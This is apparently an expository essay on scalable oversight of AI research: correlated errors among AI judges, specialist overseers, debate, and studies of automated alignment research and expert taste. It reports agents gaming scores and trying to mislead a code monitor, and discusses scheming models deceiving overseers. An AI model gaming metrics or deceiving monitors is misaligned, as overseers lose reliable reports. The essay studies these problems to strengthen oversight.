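Similarity is also linked to weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's imperfect answers. In 12 pairs of small models, this training raised the strong model's accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5% on average, and the gains were larger on tasks where the two models differed more. The study is correlational and doesn't establish that similarity caused either result.

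Later work found the same pattern in other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. When one model's answers served as the answer key for another, the scores were too high for less accurate models and too low for more accurate ones. The judging model accepts errors it shares and marks right answers wrong on questions it gets wrong itself. A weak overseer of this kind will therefore both miss a stronger system's flaws and raise false alarms about it.

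### What a panel adds

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel provides. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

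independent votes. Here *r* was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and the roughly 94% predicted if the judges were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because Kohli deliberately included sentences that people found ambiguous. But on two other sets of questions, the best judge was more accurate than the panel.

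Even the average correlation between pairs can be misleading, because a panel fails worst when every member is wrong. For example, three models might answer four questions. In one case, all three get the first question wrong, and a different model misses each of the other questions. In another, all three get the first question right, and a different pair misses each of the other questions. In both cases, each model gets two questions wrong and each pair shares exactly one error, so the correlations are identical. But all three models are wrong together on one question in the first case and on none in the second.

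Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for such shared failures among 67 models. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among their answers could have been right on those. The rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models was only about 2%, although 17 cases are too few to measure the difference precisely.

### Different overseers or better ones?

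One obvious remedy is to use overseers from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that this helped less than expected. If two overseers accept false claims at rates *a* and *b*, and their errors have correlation *r*, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

*ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose two overseers each accept 20% of false claims, and a claim passes only if both accept it. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, 10.4% of false claims pass, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Reducing the correlation to 0.3 lowers the rate to 8.8%. Keeping the correlation at 0.4 but reducing the share of false claims each overseer accepts to 15% lowers it to 7.4%.

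The researchers tested 15 models, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, shared acceptance rose slightly. A second model exposed only about two fifths of the better model's mistakes.

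Gorbett and colleagues also adapted consistency tests to find shared errors without an answer key. They asked two models about opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error.

In these experiments, the models judged the same short claims rather than each other's work. The correlations could be higher or lower for long arguments. Bowkis and colleagues expect correlation to be a serious problem in safety research, where copies of one model may run many of the experiments. Even if every study is sound, someone who treats the studies' uncertainties as independent will be too confident that the next model is safe.

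If accuracy matters more than variety, developers could train overseers specifically to check. Steinhardt's *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* describes a small model that was trained to explain what activates individual neurons in a network, and did this better than GPT-4, a much larger general model. The researchers scored the explanations by how well they predicted the neurons' actual activity, so they didn't have to trust the small model's opinion. Such training raises the overseer's Elo rating at checking without making it more capable in general.

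Steinhardt hopes that a powerful enough overseer could catch a scheming model. He suggests that one reason to trust the overseer itself is that it can be much smaller than the most advanced models, which makes it less likely to develop strange behaviour of its own. A commenter objected that as the overseen model becomes more capable, it could learn to deceive even an overseer that is superhuman at grading. Developers could reveal less about the overseer by using it only for audits, but then they could not use it to help train the model.

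The ministry could test a specialist on old reports whose flaws statisticians have found, and measure its detection rate and false alarm rate. The official would then have a reason to trust the specialist without relying on a chain of other models, but only for the kinds of flaw that statisticians can recognise.

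## Subjects with neither proof nor quick experiment

Suppose the official next asks whether the ministry should fund heat pumps now or medical research that might save more lives by 2080. The answer depends partly on how much a death in 2080 should count compared with a death this winter. Neither a proof assistant nor a trial can settle that. The ministry can't test a specialist overseer on such questions either, because it has no old reports with answers that everyone accepts.

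A critic may still notice that the report uses "benefit" in two senses, and a consistency test may show that it gives the same life different values on two pages. But a report can pass both checks and still rest on a bad view of what the ministry owes to future people. Such questions are common in philosophy, long-range strategy, and part of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

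### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

In a 2025 essay on whether AI systems could safely take over alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it:

- *"Number go up" research* has a precise measure of success, such as how well a model predicts internet text or how rarely it flatters its users.
- *Normal science* relies on experiments, but researchers also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed, what its results mean and what to try next.
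- *Conceptual research* has neither experiments nor formal methods to test it. People think about the work, argue and come to a view, and no answer arrives afterwards to show who was right. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating work that people can check by experiment or formal methods, mainly because they have a good record of evaluating it. Physicists and biologists have made clear progress and agree on much of it, and mathematicians could usually tell whether a proof was correct long before they had proof assistants. Fields with weaker checks seem to do worse. Neuroscientists have limited access to living brains, economists often can't run controlled experiments, and philosophers' disagreements can last for centuries.

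Much alignment research is normal science by this standard. The conceptual part includes describing how an AI system might become dangerous, developing safety methods that nobody can test yet, and combining many pieces of evidence to judge whether a system is safe. Some conceptual work later becomes testable. The 2018 proposal of debate was mostly conceptual, but researchers have since tested debate with people and language models. Carlsmith therefore counts work as conceptual if nobody can test it before people have to rely on it.

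He proposes automating the empirical work first. AI researchers could then run many experiments on oversight methods and what happens inside models, and people could use the best methods to evaluate conceptual work. He also distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who can't judge a string theory textbook can still ask who wrote it and how. The less an overseer can tell from the work itself, the more they depend on evidence about the process, such as how the same model behaves on tasks with known answers.

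Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that can't be tested. He also thinks conceptual work could be easier to automate than laboratory science, since it doesn't have to wait for experiments. He finds current models decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates. That is limited evidence, because a philosopher can check an undergraduate essay against arguments already known in the field, but can't check new work that way.

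### Ten failures that researchers can measure

Two studies from August 2026 show how much the kind of task matters. In the first, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents problems with a numerical score to improve. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviours included deception, flattery, revealing private information and following harmful instructions hidden in a document.

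For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions.

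The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has covered half the distance to a perfect score, so it gets 0.5. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores and takes the *n*th root. A method that scores 0.5 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third gets 0 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.33. This prevented an agent from succeeding by improving results on only the easiest benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

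The agents made progress on all ten failures. In every case, the top-scoring method also improved results on another benchmark that was hidden from the agents. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all of the tests in which another AI system tried to elicit it by conversing with the model.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas, and received 30 that covered seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. The contest was far from equal, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The human participants had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance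 to test and revise it, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The result does show how much an AI system gains from trying many ideas when a program can score each one.

Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference. With a reliable score, the agents didn't seem to need someone with good judgement to choose a direction.

Even so, the agents sometimes tried to get a better score without improving their method. The researchers identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping random variation would raise its score. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its failure.

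In another experiment in the study, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher than Sonnet on an index of general capability (158 against 156). In about 60 hours, Sonnet produced training data that raised the model's score in automated audits of the ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So a slightly weaker system can do useful safety work on a stronger one. But the audits measured which data worked, so Sonnet didn't have to recognise good behaviour unaided, and the experiment didn't test failures that have no audit.

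### Choosing between research proposals

The other study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tested a judgement with no such score. It asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers.

The researchers started with 93 proposals that people had written for a fellowship at Anthropic and had Claude Opus 4.6 infer the questions that might have prompted them. They discarded poor questions and added some of their own, which gave them 45. Claude then wrote 135 new proposals for these questions. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four people rated the proposals for each question, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

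Baig and colleagues then measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two people in the other pair, who had taken no part in that discussion.

| Preferences included | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Those of researchers with weak confidence | 56% | 46% |
| Those of researchers with medium confidence | 49% | 42% |
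| Those of researchers with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so most of these experts' preferences hardly predicted those of other experts. The only clear predictors were preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. When the ratings also had to be at least two points apart, agreement rose to 83%, though on fewer than 20 comparisons.

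The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals that meet both conditions. The proposals in a pair may address the same question or different ones. Other researchers' ratings favoured the same proposal as the experts an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts on 60% of pairs.

A model's score on 92 pairs has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. If 19 models guessed at random on every pair, there would be about an even chance that at least one of them would reach 60%. The better evidence that Fable 5 wasn't just lucky is that its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also raised its score from 46% to 58% in a version of the test where it rated one proposal at a time.

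The models had difficulty partly because they favoured proposals that closely answered the question they were given. This tendency is useful in other tasks, but the models, like the human researchers, had been instructed not to focus on it here. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. Reversing the order of the proposals also changed the models' estimates by as much as 25 percentage points. An overseer can detect this order effect by presenting the proposals in both orders, without knowing which one is better.

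Commenters on *TASTE* questioned its comparison of models with human researchers. The researchers had discussed their ratings, but the models worked alone. One of the benchmark's creators replied that it would be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that the experts had spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

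### What agreement with experts measures

TASTE measures how well a model predicts what certain experts prefer. A model that did this well could replace some of the feedback researchers get from colleagues. But nobody carried out the 50 proposals in the benchmark, so the experts' choices are not ground truth about which research would succeed. The fellowship's proposals were plans for one or two people to work for four months, so carrying out 50 similar projects would take 17 to 33 years of researchers' time. Even then, the results wouldn't settle which projects had been most worth doing.

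Agreement can be evidence of accuracy if experts make mistakes independently. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each expert identifies it with probability *a*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

If they agree 77% of the time, *a* is about 87%. But we can't tell from the agreement rate whether the experts agree because of expertise or a shared fashion. Suppose both always prefer the proposal that uses a fashionable technique, and that proposal is better only half the time. They will agree on every pair and be right on half of them.

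Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the ether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists accepted as the medium for light waves despite a lack of evidence for it. If someone had built a benchmark in 1880 from the opinions of leading physicists, a system would have lost marks for correct answers that cast doubt on the ether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually changed physicists' minds.

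The discussions recorded for TASTE suggest which disagreements evidence could resolve. About 17% arose because someone had misread a proposal, which a second reading can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and experiments could settle many of these. But in 21%, the researchers differed over how much weight to give a project's importance, chance of success or novelty, and more data might not resolve that kind of disagreement.

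A benchmark can use a later outcome instead of expert judgment. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations, a rough measure of how much they helped the field. But citations also reflect what other researchers approve of, so a popular mistake can score well too.

### Wei Dai's argument about philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety and philosophy, doubts that oversight based on human judgement can handle philosophical questions, because people have no agreed account of what makes philosophical reasoning good. Mathematicians can say what a proof must do, and physicists can say what a theory must predict. Philosophers can list some common mistakes but have no comparable test for whether an argument has established its conclusion.

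Philosophical errors therefore take a long time to discover. Once people have accepted a wrong idea, it can be hard to talk them out of it, and the views a community settles on may depend on which ideas it encountered first. Dai gives the split between analytic and continental traditions in Western philosophy as an example. Even within the analytic tradition, philosophers disagree strongly, are confident in their positions and seldom change their minds. He hopes that people still make progress in the long run, by some process he doesn't understand. But he thinks this process is fragile and could easily fail if powerful systems were searching for whatever persuades people.

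The argument seriously challenges debate and similar methods, because they reward a system for convincing a human judge. If most judges share a philosophical mistake, these methods reward a debater for exploiting it rather than correcting it.

Dai compares this to a physics debate judged by Newton's theory. The theory works well for bridges and cannonballs, but it implies that a clock in a satellite keeps the same time as one on the ground. The clocks in navigation satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day, and a system that ignored this could soon give positions that were wrong by kilometres. A debater who knew about relativity would lose the argument about the clocks. An adversary who knew where the theory fails could also choose questions that exploit its mistakes.

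One reply is that people can learn where a theory has been tested without having a better theory. Astronomers knew by 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, more than 50 years before Einstein explained why. An honest debater could use that knowledge to argue that a question lies outside the range where Newton's theory is reliable. The judge would then withhold a verdict instead of giving a wrong one.

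The ministry could treat its own rules in the same way. Suppose it discounts future deaths at 5% a year. One death today then counts as much as about 14 in 2080, which some officials might accept. But the same rule makes one death today worse than 39 billion deaths 500 years from now, several times the world's present population. An official can see that the rule shouldn't decide questions about the distant future, even without a complete theory of what people owe to future generations.

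This reply limits what people can use AI for. Even if a system has a better theory, its overseers can act only on questions that the old theory handles well. That could be enough unless success depends on the better theory, for example because a rival is already using it.

The comparison with physics is also weaker than it looks. Measurements revealed the problem with Mercury, and anyone with a good telescope could repeat them. The only sign of a problem with the ministry's rule is a conclusion that most people find absurd, and philosophers often disagree about whether such a conclusion refutes a principle or is a surprising truth. The reply therefore works where nearly everyone sees that a rule fails, but it leaves many contested questions unanswered.

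Another participant in the same discussion distinguished questions whose answers are hard to find from questions that have no ground truth. He put ethics in the second group, where people can only compare their intuitions and decide what they want. On this view, measuring how often overseers detect false moral conclusions makes no sense, because there is no fact about which conclusions are false. Overseers could still look for invalid steps and false factual premises. He agreed that people might lose most of the value of the future by deliberating badly, but considered this a separate problem from making debate work.

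Separating the two problems makes debate easier to study, but it doesn't answer Dai's objection. An official who relies on an AI system's advice about future generations faces both problems at once, and persuasive arguments can lead people to a moral view they would have rejected after longer reflection.

### Carrying methods over from fields with answers

A more hopeful proposal, associated with the researcher Carl Shulman, is to develop ways of reasoning on questions with known answers and then apply them where answers are unavailable. Developers would compare many methods on mathematics, forecasting and past scientific problems, keep those that reach the truth most often, and have AI systems use them on philosophy and strategy. The overseer would rely on a method's record and would not have to judge each new argument.

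The proposal has some support, because many flaws in reasoning are the same in every field. Someone arguing about future generations can change the meaning of a word halfway through, count the same evidence twice or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. A system that has learned to catch these mistakes in physics could plausibly catch them in ethics too.

The main objection is that the right methods may differ between fields. A mathematician should drop a general claim after finding one counterexample. Someone who applied that rule to ethics and treated every unwelcome result as a counterexample might have no principles left. Forecasters do well by asking how often similar events happened before, but nobody has a record of how often similar moral principles turned out to be true. A method could succeed in fields with checkable answers because of features that philosophy lacks.

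Bowkis and colleagues describe the same difficulty in AI safety research. Suppose developers want a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. They might train it on an easier task, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests measure honesty poorly, the model can become excellent at predicting their results and remain bad at designing experiments. The developers couldn't observe this directly, because they couldn't score the experiment designs, which is why they chose the easier task.

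The two August studies give a little evidence on whether such skills carry over. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models at long tasks with checkable results, but both scored near chance on TASTE. This suggests that such ability doesn't transfer automatically. It is weaker evidence against Shulman's proposal, because nobody had selected these models' ways of reasoning for reliability across many fields, and the experts' preferences may be a poor standard.

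A fairer test would use questions that were once purely conceptual but can now be tested. Researchers could give a system only what people had written by 2018, ask which proposals for AI safety would work and why, and compare its judgements with the results of later experiments. Bowkis and colleagues suggest something similar, using research finished after a model's training data ends. Such a test would still leave out questions that never become testable, and methods might differ most on those.

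### Mistakes that people share

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. A task must meet both conditions. Recognising a bus in a picture meets only the first, because people can't easily define what makes a picture show a bus but reliably recognise one. By contrast, researchers may consistently overestimate what a test on a small model shows about a much more powerful one.

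The distinction matters because, as with panels of AI judges, adding reviewers does not correct a mistake that all of them make.

Science often corrects shared mistakes through repeated attempts, because experiments eventually produce results that a wrongly accepted theory can't explain. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research can't rely on this. If researchers wrongly conclude that a very capable system is safe, they may discover the mistake only after releasing it.

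AI systems may also make mistakes that human reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent that builds a test for scheming might save it in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. The mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it, but a reviewer used to checking human work may never look at the file name.

Developers can make some fairly simple improvements, such as choosing and training judges carefully, or having them give their opinions separately, see one another's reasons and then revise, as in the *Delphi method*. The paired discussions in TASTE were similar. Sharing reasons helps when one person has misread something that another has understood, but much less when everyone starts with the same false assumption.

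The Institute's researchers have also looked for ways to keep a verdict from depending on questions that people systematically get wrong. Suppose people consistently misjudge one in ten of the smaller questions that make up arguments in some field. If the errors fall at random, an argument that rests on ten of these smaller questions has about a 35% chance of avoiding every misjudged one. If an honest debater has five separate arguments of this kind for the same true conclusion, there is an 88% chance that at least one avoids them all.

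The debater would have to know which argument that is, and a dishonest opponent could use the same knowledge to steer the judge towards questions the judge gets wrong. The protocol must make it easier for an honest debater to avoid the judge's errors than for a dishonest one to exploit them. The debate-based safety case also needs human answers good enough to train on. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing protocols break a question into smaller ones and assume a person can judge each correctly, but in alignment research experts will still disagree on some of them. Breaking up the question helps only if people judge the parts better than the whole.

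They propose experiments in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. They also suggest having non-experts work on questions that experts can answer, as in sandwiching. Both experiments would show how well a protocol deals with known mistakes, but they wouldn't reveal a mistake that all the experts share.
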